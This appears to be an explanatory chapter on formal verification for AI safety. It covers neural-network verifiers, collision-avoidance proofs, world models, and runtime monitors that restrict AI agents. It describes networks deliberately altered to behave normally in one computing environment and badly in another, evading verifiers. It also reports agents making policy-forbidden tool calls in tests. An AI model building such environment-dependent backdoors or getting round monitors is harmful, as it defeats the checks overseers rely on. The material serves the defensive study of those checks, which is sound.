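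Careful verifiers account for their own rounding with interval arithmetic. They replace each number with a lower and an upper bound and round outward, so the exact answer stays between them. But this protects against only one order of operations. Adding 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision gives exactly 2, and both bounds are also 2. Starting with 2²⁴ instead loses each 1 to rounding and gives 0, which is outside the bounds. Szász and colleagues proved that this can happen with any fixed rounding rule if the hardware may perform the operations in any order.

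They then altered an MNIST network in several ways so that it behaved normally in some computing environments and badly in others. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another version's behavior depended on the order of additions. With the Flux library on an ordinary processor, its accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% when the batch size increased from one image to ten.

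Szász and colleagues gave these networks to eight verifiers, one of them in three different setups, for a total of ten. A verifier passed if it never declared an altered network robust on any of 100 test images:

| What triggers the bad behavior | Setups that passed |
|---|---|
| A different precision | 0 of 10 |
| A different order, easy to detect | 10 of 10 |
| A different order, harder to detect | 4 of 10 |
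| A different order, hardest to detect | 0 of 10 |

None of the verifiers was practically sound. Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on the harder network to luck, because their theorems show that those verifiers offer no guarantee against such changes. The hardest network is a less realistic threat, since its bad behavior appeared in none of the eight environments they tried. The precision result is more troubling, because switching to a smaller number format is a common way to cut the cost of running a network.

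Some of these verifiers had a reputation for handling rounding correctly. DeepPoly, for example, is part of the ERAN toolkit, which Murray describes as sound for floating-point networks. But when Szász and colleagues ran DeepPoly in double precision, it failed to detect a network that misbehaves in single precision. ERAN has a single-precision setting, but in Murray's tests it proved almost nothing on four of five image networks. An auditor who reads "floating-point sound" should ask which number formats and orders of addition the claim covers.

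Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier, but they describe when one is feasible. If the deployed system always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can follow that order and use interval arithmetic to give a valid guarantee. The error bound behind Murray's new check holds for any order of additions, although the Rocq proof fixes a single order. The method should therefore resist alterations that depend on order, but Murray's certifier can't yet process the type of network that Szász and colleagues altered.

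Verifying the network's actual code would avoid the problem, since the code determines the number format and the order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of them and a wrong one on 3%. The tools couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

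For now, a certificate should come with a record of the number format, library version, processor and batch size it assumes, so that the auditor can compare these with the deployed system's settings. The auditor can also run the certified inputs through both the deployed system and a double-precision copy. Large differences between the two sets of scores, like those in Murray's altered networks, are a reason to distrust the certificates.

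### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual competition between verification tools. Thirteen tools took part, compared with seven in the previous year's rankings (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). For each problem, a tool has to prove that a network has a given property or find a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

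The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. Because of rounding, in earlier years the organizers accepted counterexamples that violated the problem's constraints by up to a small tolerance. One tool could then correctly prove a property while another earned points for "refuting" it with an input just outside the permitted range.

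Since 2026 the input has to meet the specification exactly. The organizers run it through one fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample counts and tools that claimed a proof lose points. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but no other tool loses any. This is a sensible compromise, but a borderline counterexample might disappear on another computer, and Ladner and colleagues admit that the rule doesn't define validity for every implementation.

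The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It builds on two of the verifiers that failed the tests by Szász and colleagues, and Murray lists it among the tools that assume exact arithmetic. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

One set of problems, SoundnessBench, tests whether verifiers claim too much. Its designers hid counterexamples in some of the 60 problems where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. The results for the seven tools listed were mixed:

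| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

A penalty may mean a false proof or just a missing or invalid counterexample, so the last column isn't a count of false proofs. Most of the tools did well here, but SoundnessBench tests for ordinary verifier mistakes, so a perfect score is no evidence that a certificate still holds when the hardware changes.

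Another result shows how much the scoring depends on someone finding a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems about small vision transformers and received full marks, while the competition's winner proved only 123. ACT came tenth overall and gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems. Its 200 proofs may all be right, but the problem set's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

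An auditor can't settle such a case by running a small trusted kernel, as with a Lean proof, because the competition doesn't yet require tools to output proofs that another program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal. Until then, the auditor has to trust the whole verifier.

The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which concern changes to a single pixel. Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Most tools proved less than half of the properties for the vision transformers, which have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Murray notes that Lipschitz-based certification has reached networks with billions of parameters, but without accounting for rounding.

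### What a correct certificate leaves out

If the arithmetic is right and the certificate holds on the company's servers, the company knows that requests very close to a particular request get the same label, but not whether that label is correct.

This specification is weak because a network that labels every request "normal" satisfies it at every input and for any radius. Real networks can also be robust on inputs they misclassify. In exact arithmetic, Murray's certifier certified 82.88% of the particle-collision data, but only 62.69% of the data was both certified and correctly classified, so about a fifth of all the test inputs had certified wrong answers. Murray therefore also reports verified robust accuracy, the share of inputs that are both certified and correctly classified, and an auditor should ask for that figure. It is still measured only on a test set whose correct answers are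 already known.

The permitted changes are also small. With a radius of 0.3, a change spread evenly over an image of a handwritten digit alters each pixel by less than three of its 255 brightness steps. Moving the digit a few pixels to the side can change the image far more, although a person would hardly notice. A larger radius doesn't solve this, because a large enough change can turn a 3 into an 8, and the network should then change its answer.

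Researchers have tried to describe more natural changes. One set of competition problems covers images from a camera that moves slightly, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter. Another uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of a digit, and the proof covers everything that network can generate within a certain range. This is closer to real use, but someone has to check that the slanted digits the second network generates match real handwriting.

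Language is harder still, because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between sentences. The safeNLP problems concern networks that recognize, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers rewrote each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn the versions into lists of numbers, and took the smallest box containing them. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The best tools proved it for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples for the other 662. A proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces its input, and a new way of asking the same question may fall outside the box.

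The Lipschitz check is fast enough to run on each request as it arrives, so a company isn't limited to inputs chosen in advance and can send uncertified requests to a person. This helps defend against a fraudster who makes tiny adjustments to get past the classifier, but not against one who invents a new kind of fraud that the network confidently labels "normal". Likewise, an AI agent that reliably carries out a harmful order despite small changes in wording is robust in this sense.

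Some verification problems state a safety property for the whole range of situations a system might face. In the problem set cersyve, a neural network marks which states of a controlled machine are safe. A verifier has to show that no marked state breaks the safety rules and that the machine always moves from a marked state to a marked state. These are two of the three requirements for the spending guard's invariant, except that here the network decides which states satisfy the invariant. The leading tools proved 6 of the 12 cases and refuted the other 6. These systems have only two to six numbers describing the state and at most about 4,000 parameters.

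A proof that a neural network controls a machine safely needs a formal model of how the machine moves. In one set of problems about keeping a drone stable, that model is a second small neural network, which researchers trained to approximate the equations of flight. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the other 12. The 68 proofs are about that approximation, and a real drone in a gust of wind may move differently.

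## Checking the assumptions about the environment

The drone proofs depend on a formal description of how a drone flies. Any proof about an AI system that acts in the world needs a similar description, which AI safety researchers call a world model. It covers everything outside the system that can affect the theorem's conclusion, such as roads, weather, other machines and people. As with any formal model, the proof can't show that the world model is accurate.

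### Braking on a wet road

Suppose a controller has to stop a car before it reaches a parked truck. If the brakes slow the car by b meters per second every second, a car traveling at v meters per second needs v²/(2b) meters to stop. The designers assume b is 8 m/s², which is realistic on a dry road. The controller therefore brakes fully once the distance to the truck falls to v²/16 meters. At 20 m/s, that is 25 m.

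The proof uses the invariant d ≥ v²/16. During braking, d shrinks at a rate of v, the car's speed. The right side shrinks at the same rate, since its derivative is 2v · (−8)/16 = −v. The inequality therefore holds until v is 0, when it becomes d ≥ 0, so the car stops in time.

On a wet road the brakes may deliver only 4 m/s², and the car needs 50 m to stop. The right side of the invariant now shrinks half as fast as d, so the invariant fails as soon as braking starts. The car hits the truck at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. The theorem is still true, because it covers only cars whose brakes deliver 8 m/s².

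The designers could instead assume that the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s². The controller would then start braking at 50 m, and the new theorem would cover both wet and dry roads, but the car would brake earlier than it needs to in good weather. The car could still fail to stop in time on ice, because at 1 m/s² it needs 200 m. Without a lower limit on b, no stopping distance is long enough, so the proof needs some assumption about the road.

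A software system's environment includes its network connections. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that a misconfiguration left test systems connected to the internet when they were believed to be isolated. A proof that assumed isolation would not have applied to those tests.

### What was proved about ACAS X

One of the most thorough attempts to compare a proof with a real physical system involves ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. It detects nearby aircraft and gives the pilot vertical instructions, called advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not climb". It is meant to prevent near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

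ACAS X chooses advisories from a very large table of scores, which a computer optimized to make near collisions unlikely without bothering pilots too often. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) treats the table as too large to verify directly, so it proves a theorem about an idealized encounter and then checks the table against that theorem.

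The idealized encounter has two aircraft, the pilot's own and an intruder, and it makes these assumptions:

- The system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn.
- The pilot starts to comply within a stated delay and accelerates up or down at no less than a stated rate, usually a quarter of gravity.

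For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory always avoids a near collision. They started from the weakest response the model allows. A pilot in level flight who receives "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" and reacts at once takes about 3.1 seconds to reach that rate and about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. If an intruder flying level at the same altitude will be within 500 feet horizontally before the pilot has gained those 100 feet, the encounter is outside the safe region. A pilot who climbs harder only gets farther above the intruder, so checking the weakest response also covers stronger responses.

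*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the theorem in a compact form. With the safe region written as Safe and an extra pair of brackets, it is:

(init ∧ Safe) → [(((advisory; ?Safe) ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

The part in square brackets describes the encounter as a loop. In each round, the system either issues an advisory that passes the test Safe or keeps the old one (skip). The pilot then chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft move according to the equations of motion. The star allows any number of rounds. The whole formula means that if the encounter starts in a safe region and meets some basic conditions (init), every run avoids a near collision (nocol). It works like a Hoare triple, except that the program includes continuous motion.

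Jeannin and colleagues proved this in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. They used two descriptions of the safe region. One refers to every future moment and makes the proof easier, while the other is plain arithmetic that a computer can evaluate quickly. They also proved the two equivalent, so the proof also applies to the arithmetic description.

### Comparing the theorem with the tables

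The comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 grid points of the table. A point counted as a counterexample if ACAS X's advisory failed the safety test but a different advisory would have passed. With a pilot delay of three seconds, about 15 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples.

Jeannin and colleagues label the other 97.7% "safe or unresolvable" because they include encounters in which no available advisory passes the test. For example, if two aircraft are already too close head-on, even the best possible system can't guarantee safety.

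In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute toward an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both continue, they reach the same altitude while still far apart horizontally, and are about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they pass each other. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, the intruder keeps descending, and about 20 seconds later they are 67 feet apart vertically. The main cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, and the developers started improving that part of the system.

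Most counterexamples were less alarming. The theorem treats each advisory as if the pilot might follow it forever, but ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved a second theorem in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, which also accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent the near collision. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The remaining cases deserve more attention because a later advisory may come too late to prevent the near collision.

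As Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison tested the table and did not prove anything about ACAS X itself. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between grid points, so in the middle of a cell it can choose an advisory that it would choose at none of the corners. The comparison also left out corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the ground is close. But it used a theorem about idealized aircraft to identify specific encounters that engineers could investigate, which led to design changes. Simulation is a useful complement, and the ACAS X team had independently used it to find one of the unexpected behaviors.

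The assumption that intruders fly straight is the easiest to doubt, because a pilot who sees another aircraft may well turn or climb. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) replaces this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder can make any maneuver within a limit, even the worst possible one. It proves that from a safe region, the pilot always has a response that avoids a near collision. The proof needs the limit because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more maneuverable aircraft.

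The new theorem still assumes that the pilot follows the advisory. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after air traffic control and TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, gave conflicting instructions. A proof that assumes pilots always comply doesn't cover that situation, even if it models the aircraft's motion accurately.

### Checking the world while the system runs

A world model can't be tested in every situation beforehand, but software can check whether it fits the current one. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such a check automatically from the formal model. The safety proof shows that every run of the formal model is safe. At each step, the monitor checks whether some run of the model could lead from the previous measurements to the current ones. If so, the proof covers what has just happened; otherwise, the monitor switches to a fallback action. KeYmaera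 X, the successor to KeYmaera, reduces this check to arithmetic on the measurements and proves that the arithmetic is correct.

Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. Suppose it holds 10 liters, and x is the amount of water in it. The controller chooses a flow f in liters per second, where a negative flow drains the tank, and makes a new choice at least once a second. The formal model leads to two checks:

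1. **Before the controller acts**, f must be at least −1 and at most 10 − x. If the tank contains 9.5 liters and the controller asks for a flow of 0.8, the monitor rejects the request and closes the inlet.
2. **After the water has moved**, the new amount must be x + f·t, where t is the time that has passed. If the tank contained 5 liters, the flow was 0.5 and a second later the sensor reads 5.9, water is coming from a source that isn't in the model.

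The first check is very useful for AI because it doesn't depend on how the controller works. The monitor rejects unsafe choices before they take effect, so the controller can be an unverified neural network. Jeannin and colleagues suggested the same arrangement for ACAS X, in which a monitor would test each advisory against the safe regions and replace any unsafe advisory with a safe one.

The second check can only detect a problem that has already begun. In the example, the unexplained inflow is 0.4 liters per second, so draining the tank at 1 liter per second is enough. If a burst pipe added 3 liters per second, the sensor would read 8.5 after a second, and the tank would overflow within another second even with the drain fully open. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety only if there is a known limit on how far reality can depart from the model. Without that limit, the monitor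 can still raise the alarm early, but the fallback may not prevent the failure.

The car on the wet road has the same problem. A monitor would detect almost immediately that the car is slowing at 4 m/s² instead of 8, but by then the car is 25 m from the truck and already braking as hard as it can. To be useful, the monitor has to detect poor grip earlier, for instance when the driver brakes gently at a junction. It could then limit the speed to 14 m/s, so that the car can stop within 25 m even on the wet road.

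A monitor can also check only the quantities that someone chose to model and measure. For the spending guard, it could compare `counter` with the bank's record of payments after each request. This would reveal a second copy of the guard after that copy's first payment, but not purchases made with the company card, because they don't appear in that record.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) connected these monitors to running code in *VeriPhy*. Their tools produce a controller and monitors with proofs that extend to the executable program, and the team tried the result on ordinary robotics hardware. The main remaining safety assumption is that the physical environment behaves as the model describes, and the monitors check this during operation.

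An auditor should ask for three things about each environmental assumption: the worst measured value, the sensor that would detect a violation, and the time or distance the fallback needs. For the car, these are the lowest braking rate measured on the roads where it will drive, a sensor that measures tire grip, and the stopping distance at that braking rate. If the car needs more room to stop than it has left when the sensor reacts, detecting the violation doesn't restore the proof's guarantee.

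### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this method from aircraft and water tanks to advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components: a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that harm never occurs or an upper limit on its probability.

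Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Scale | A low level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 4: a model proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws |
| Safety specification | 0–7 | 1: judgments by a group of people | 6: a handwritten definition of a broad safety property |
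| Verifier | 0–10 | 2: a standard set of tests | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. The levels help an auditor see which component is weakest, since a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator is only as good as the simulator. But a world model's level describes how people built it more than how well it matches the real environment. Dalrymple and colleagues put handwritten models of known environments, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. The ACAS X model would therefore rank near the top of the world-model scale, even though it assumes that the intruder aircraft never turns.

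World models can also include the probability that they are wrong. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million and about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The proof is the same in both cases, so the strength of the guarantee depends almost entirely on ε, which people have to estimate from evidence.

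For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a world model that covers road layouts, weather and the behavior of other drivers. Monitors check during the drive that the model's assumptions still hold, and if they don't, a backup system takes over with a simpler specification and weaker assumptions. This is close to ModelPlex, except that part of the world model is learned from data.

### Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and the replies

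Like Fetzer, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Dickson adds that we have no complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology, and that human behavior is even harder to describe with such rules. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain internal faults in the landing software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed.

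Dickson also sees data as an obstacle, because a precise prediction needs precise information about the starting conditions as well as the right rules. In 2022 a leading simulation of a single, deliberately simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. Predicting how a new virus affects a person would mean simulating trillions of more complicated cells for much longer.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model needs to be accurate but not exact. It can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature, and such a limit may not require complete data about the starting conditions. The assumption that brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² is also a limit of this kind. Using limits avoids the need for a perfect simulation, but somebody still has to show that they hold. Engineers can measure braking on many roads, but it is often unclear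 what to measure for a new virus or a crowd of people.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof relative to a world model leaves the safety problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because developers now have to show that the world model is right. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent that time directly on what could go wrong and why.

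Proving a system safe under a model of its environment shifts the difficulty to checking that model, but ACAS X shows that the shift can be worthwhile. The assumptions about the two aircraft fit on a page, and engineers can dispute them one by one, which nobody could do with a table of hundreds of billions of points. The benefit depends on having a model of the environment that is much simpler than the system but still includes what matters. Such a model is possible for aircraft in flight, at least for a few seconds at a time.

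Both critics use DNA synthesis as an example where such a model is missing. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed requiring safety proofs for machines that make DNA to order, which could produce something dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The reply to the critics suggests a much narrower check of whether any protein encoded by the DNA could help a virus enter human cells, but concedes that even this is too hard at present. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and because it tests only for the ability to enter cells, a proof would not cover harm by another route.

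Dalrymple and colleagues give a more modest example, a machine that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. This looks much more feasible, because the machine compares sequences with a list and needs no model of the human body. But its specification is weaker, because the list can't include a pathogen nobody has thought of.

Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's coauthors, replied to Dickson that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience. Engineering fields also have formal models and rules for safe design, and people are starting to write these models in proof assistants. But engineers usually get the numbers in such models, such as the grip of a tire on a wet road, from measurements rather than deriving them from particle physics. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends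 on facts about human cells.

Omohundro also argues, more convincingly, that people don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. Omohundro wants to start with infrastructure such as software, cryptography and computer hardware, so that an attacker with powerful AI finds fewer weaknesses. That is a smaller goal than proving that an AI system never causes harm, and seL4 is evidence that people can reach it for some software.

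Dalrymple and colleagues also support the larger goal by arguing that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because a dangerous AI system would have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans. This doesn't quite follow, because a model good enough for one plan that works may not cover every plan an attacker might try, as a safety proof requires.

They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. As with seL4's published list of assumptions, stating them helps only if someone checks them.

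The critics and defenders also disagree about how strong a guarantee must be. The defenders would accept a limit such as a 1% chance of failure. Dickson answers that such a limit is of little interest for a machine that might make a pathogen, because one failure could be catastrophic and people will try to cause it. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The same limit might be acceptable for a power grid that can recover from a brief fault.

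Much of the remaining disagreement is about which systems the approach suits. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends it for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that are scientifically well understood, and advises against it for chatbots, because language is too open-ended. The paper also relies on backups where the world model may be wrong. In one design, a capable but unverified controller runs the system only while a simpler, trusted controller could still bring it back to safety. Verification then has to cover only the next few steps, but it still requires knowing what the trusted controller can do, which for the car depends on the braking rate.

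### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas was supposed to come from Safeguarded AI, a program run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One strand, TA1, would build tools for writing world models and checking proofs. Another, TA2, would use advanced AI within a general method for producing systems with guarantees. ARIA had planned for the main phase of TA2 to run throughout 2026 and 2027.

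TA2 never started. In an interview published in November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting a TA2 team and would widen TA1 instead. The TA1 tools were originally meant mainly for software that controls physical systems, but they will now also be used to verify software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists TA2 as cancelled.

In May 2026 ARIA updated the program's thesis to focus on these tools and on cybersecurity, citing the rapid advance of AI, and invited funding applications until July 1. The program aims to show that the tools are useful in cybersecurity, so an auditor can't yet cite their usefulness there as evidence that the approach works. The thesis still lists balancing energy grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials among the eventual benefits.

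Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because much of the environment is software, which people can describe exactly. The difficulty still depends on the claim. To prove that a program resists attack, developers need a model of the program and of what attackers can send it. They would need a model of every server an AI agent can reach, including undiscovered bugs, to prove that the agent never damages anyone else's server.

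## Auditing a proof about AI agents from claim to verdict

Nobody can model every server an AI agent might reach, but a company can limit which requests its agent sends. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives a Lean proof of a theorem about such a limit. Its example is an agent that a security firm uses to test a client's web servers for weaknesses. The firm needs the agent to be good at attacking, so it can't make the agent harmless and has to restrict it to attacks the client has authorized.

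The client has instructed the agent to test the subdomains of example.com using only GET and HEAD requests, the two kinds of web request meant for reading. The agent must not access local files or start programs. It may send at most 10,000 requests and report only to the operator's dashboard.

### The theorem about contracts

David and colleagues treat everything the agent does to the outside world as a sequence of events, called a trace. An event might be a network request, a file access or the start of a program. A contract C turns the client's instructions into conditions. After a trace τ, a new event e is admissible if it meets all five:

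1. Its target is in scope.
2. The contract allows this kind of effect.
3. The contract doesn't also forbid it.
4. Together with the events in τ, it stays within every budget.
5. Any disclosure it declares goes to an authorized recipient.

A trace satisfies the contract, written τ ⊨ C, if every event in it was admissible when it occurred. A monitor stands between the agent and the outside world. It takes the events P that the agent proposes, one at a time, lets the admissible ones through and drops the rest. Run_C(P) is the trace that results. The central theorem is:

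for every contract C and every finite sequence P, Run_C(P) ⊨ C

Suppose the agent requests a page from api.example.com, and the server redirects it to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor allows the first request but drops the redirected one because example-corp.com is a different domain. The theorem covers every sequence P, so it holds without any assumption about the AI model that proposes the events. Even if the model were badly trained or following hostile instructions, the trace would still satisfy the contract.

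The proof is by induction. An empty trace satisfies every contract. If the trace so far satisfies C, dropping an event leaves the trace unchanged, and letting one through adds an event that meets the five conditions.

Lean also checked several results about combining contracts. One shows that if C′ is at least as strict as C in every respect and counts costs the same way, any trace that satisfies C′ also satisfies C. The security firm can therefore add stricter rules of its own without breaking the client's.

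### Six steps and what each one finds

The audit starts with the checker. David and colleagues provide the Lean source, a pinned Lean version, a build log and a table that matches each claim in the paper to a named Lean theorem. They intend the proof to be checked by running `lake build`, Lean's ordinary build command. That is reasonable for an honest proof, but an auditor should also print the axioms behind `Formal.enforcement_soundness`. The paper is from May 2026, so its Lean version predates that summer's kernel fixes, and the auditor should repeat the check with current kernels.

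The next step is to test for emptiness. The central theorem has no hypotheses that could contradict each other, and its conclusion can fail. Without the monitor, the trace would include the request to example-corp.com and violate the contract. The theorem is therefore not vacuous, but it has less content than its name, "enforcement soundness", might suggest. Here is a simplified version in which an arbitrary test `ok` replaces the five conditions:

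```lean
variable {Event : Type}

def run (ok : List Event → Event → Bool) (proposed : List Event) :
    List Event :=
  proposed.foldl (fun done e => if ok done e then done ++ [e] else done) []

inductive Satisfies (ok : List Event → Event → Bool) : List Event → Prop
  | empty : Satisfies ok []
  | next {done : List Event} {e : Event} :
      Satisfies ok done → ok done e = true → Satisfies ok (done ++ [e])

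theorem sound (ok : List Event → Event → Bool) (proposed : List Event) :
    Satisfies ok (run ok proposed)
```

The same induction would prove `sound` even if `ok` accepted only events with prime-numbered timestamps. The theorem shows that a filter lets through only what passes its test. Any safety comes from the five conditions and from having the filter in place.

Three of the supporting results are emptier still:

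- **Finite witnesses.** If a trace violates C, some prefix of it violates C. Every trace is a prefix of itself, so this is true of any property at all. A useful version would add that no later event can repair the violation, which is also true here.
- **Determinism.** If P₁ = P₂, then Run_C(P₁) = Run_C(P₂). This is true of every function.
- **The boundary of enforcement.** This theorem describes which properties a monitor can enforce. It assumes both directions of an "if and only if" and concludes the "if and only if". David and colleagues call it a schema and warn that someone still has to prove the two directions.

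The auditor tests the strength of the specification with a monitor that drops every event. Its trace is always empty and so satisfies every contract, but the agent can't do any work. David and colleagues define a property called transparency that would exclude this monitor. It requires the monitor to leave a proposed sequence unchanged if the sequence already satisfies the contract. Run_C has this property, and a short induction would prove it, but none of the 14 entries in their table of Lean theorems is that proof. The contracts also can't express testing hours or a limit on requests per minute, which a client might well want. David and colleagues leave these to future extensions.

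The most important assumption is that every relevant effect of the agent appears as an event and reaches the monitor before it happens. David and colleagues call this the Effect Observability Assumption. They give anyone who deploys the system three duties:

- represent every real effect by a correct event
- make sure that every event reaches the monitor first, and that a refused event can't take effect
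- record every disclosure that the contract is supposed to control

The operator must also trust the monitor's code and the contract itself. Lean proved none of this. Part of the Lean code describes a "concrete deployment" and proves that its traces satisfy the contract, but it uses a true-or-false flag to represent whether the monitor is in place, and the theorem applies when the flag is true. Setting the flag in Lean doesn't put a monitor on the company's network, just as writing `paid = counter` didn't change the company's account.

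The paper presents a formal model and not a working monitor, so there is no code to inspect. A working monitor would have to sit where web requests are still readable, such as in a web proxy, because software deep in the operating system can detect where an encrypted request is going but not whether it is a GET request.

The last thing to check is the environment. The client authorized domain names, but the monitor compares network addresses, which another program looks up in advance. A name can move to a new address, so the contract has to fix the addresses for a stated period and require a new lookup when it ends. Some subdomains may also point to another company's servers, and the client may have no right to authorize attacks on those. Before writing the contract, somebody has to settle which servers the client can authorize attacks on.

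The arithmetic step doesn't apply here, since the theorem says nothing about the AI model's own calculations.

To their credit, David and colleagues make most of these distinctions themselves. They distinguish a derivation that Lean's kernel has checked from its application to a deployment, which requires further assumptions. They also state that they didn't use Lean to validate claims about deployment. An auditor filling in an assumption table for this theorem would correctly write "Nobody" under "Who checked it" in every row about the deployed system, and the paper doesn't suggest otherwise.

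### A policy that runs in Lean

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) closes part of the gap between the formal model and the code. Its system checks each action an AI agent proposes against a policy written in Lean. Lean's compiler translates the same definitions used in the proofs into the code that runs. A script also rejects any exported theorem that depends on `sorry` or a nonstandard axiom.

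Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on five AI models acting as customer service agents for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The agents made at least 33 tool calls that the Lean policy forbids when they ran without LeanGuard, and none when they ran with it. The theorem predicts that result, so the test mainly adds evidence that the researchers connected LeanGuard to the tools correctly.

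The researchers also looked for problems that the Lean policy might miss. An AI judge compared each conversation with the original English policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 5.6% with it, or 6.5% when LeanGuard also explained its refusals to the agent. LeanGuard had allowed every call in the conversations that were still flagged, so either the judge was wrong or the Lean policy or its inputs were. The researchers examined 88 of these conversations and found both kinds of error. In some, the judge had ignored evidence that LeanGuard had checked. In others, the Lean policy lacked a requirement, or the record of a customer's consent was wrong.

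Sankar and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to the reviewed policy. They assume that LeanGuard receives accurate information about the shop's or airline's records and that every consequential call passes through it. These assumptions are close to the Effect Observability Assumption, but here an auditor can test the connections of a real program.

Their second benchmark shows why it matters whether a guard permits useful work. They gave the agents permission to read records but not to change them. The agents' success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because many of those tasks required changing records.

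LeanGuard can also search for a permitted version of a refused call and prove that the policy allows it. If a customer has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and the agent tries to spend 70, LeanGuard might propose 40. The spending guard's specification left open whether to allow such partial payments. Sankar and colleagues let the search propose a smaller amount only when the task allows one.

### Cedar, written twice

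Cedar is an open-source language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed for writing access policies. A policy permits or forbids an action, such as reading a task list. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy matches it and no "forbid" policy does.

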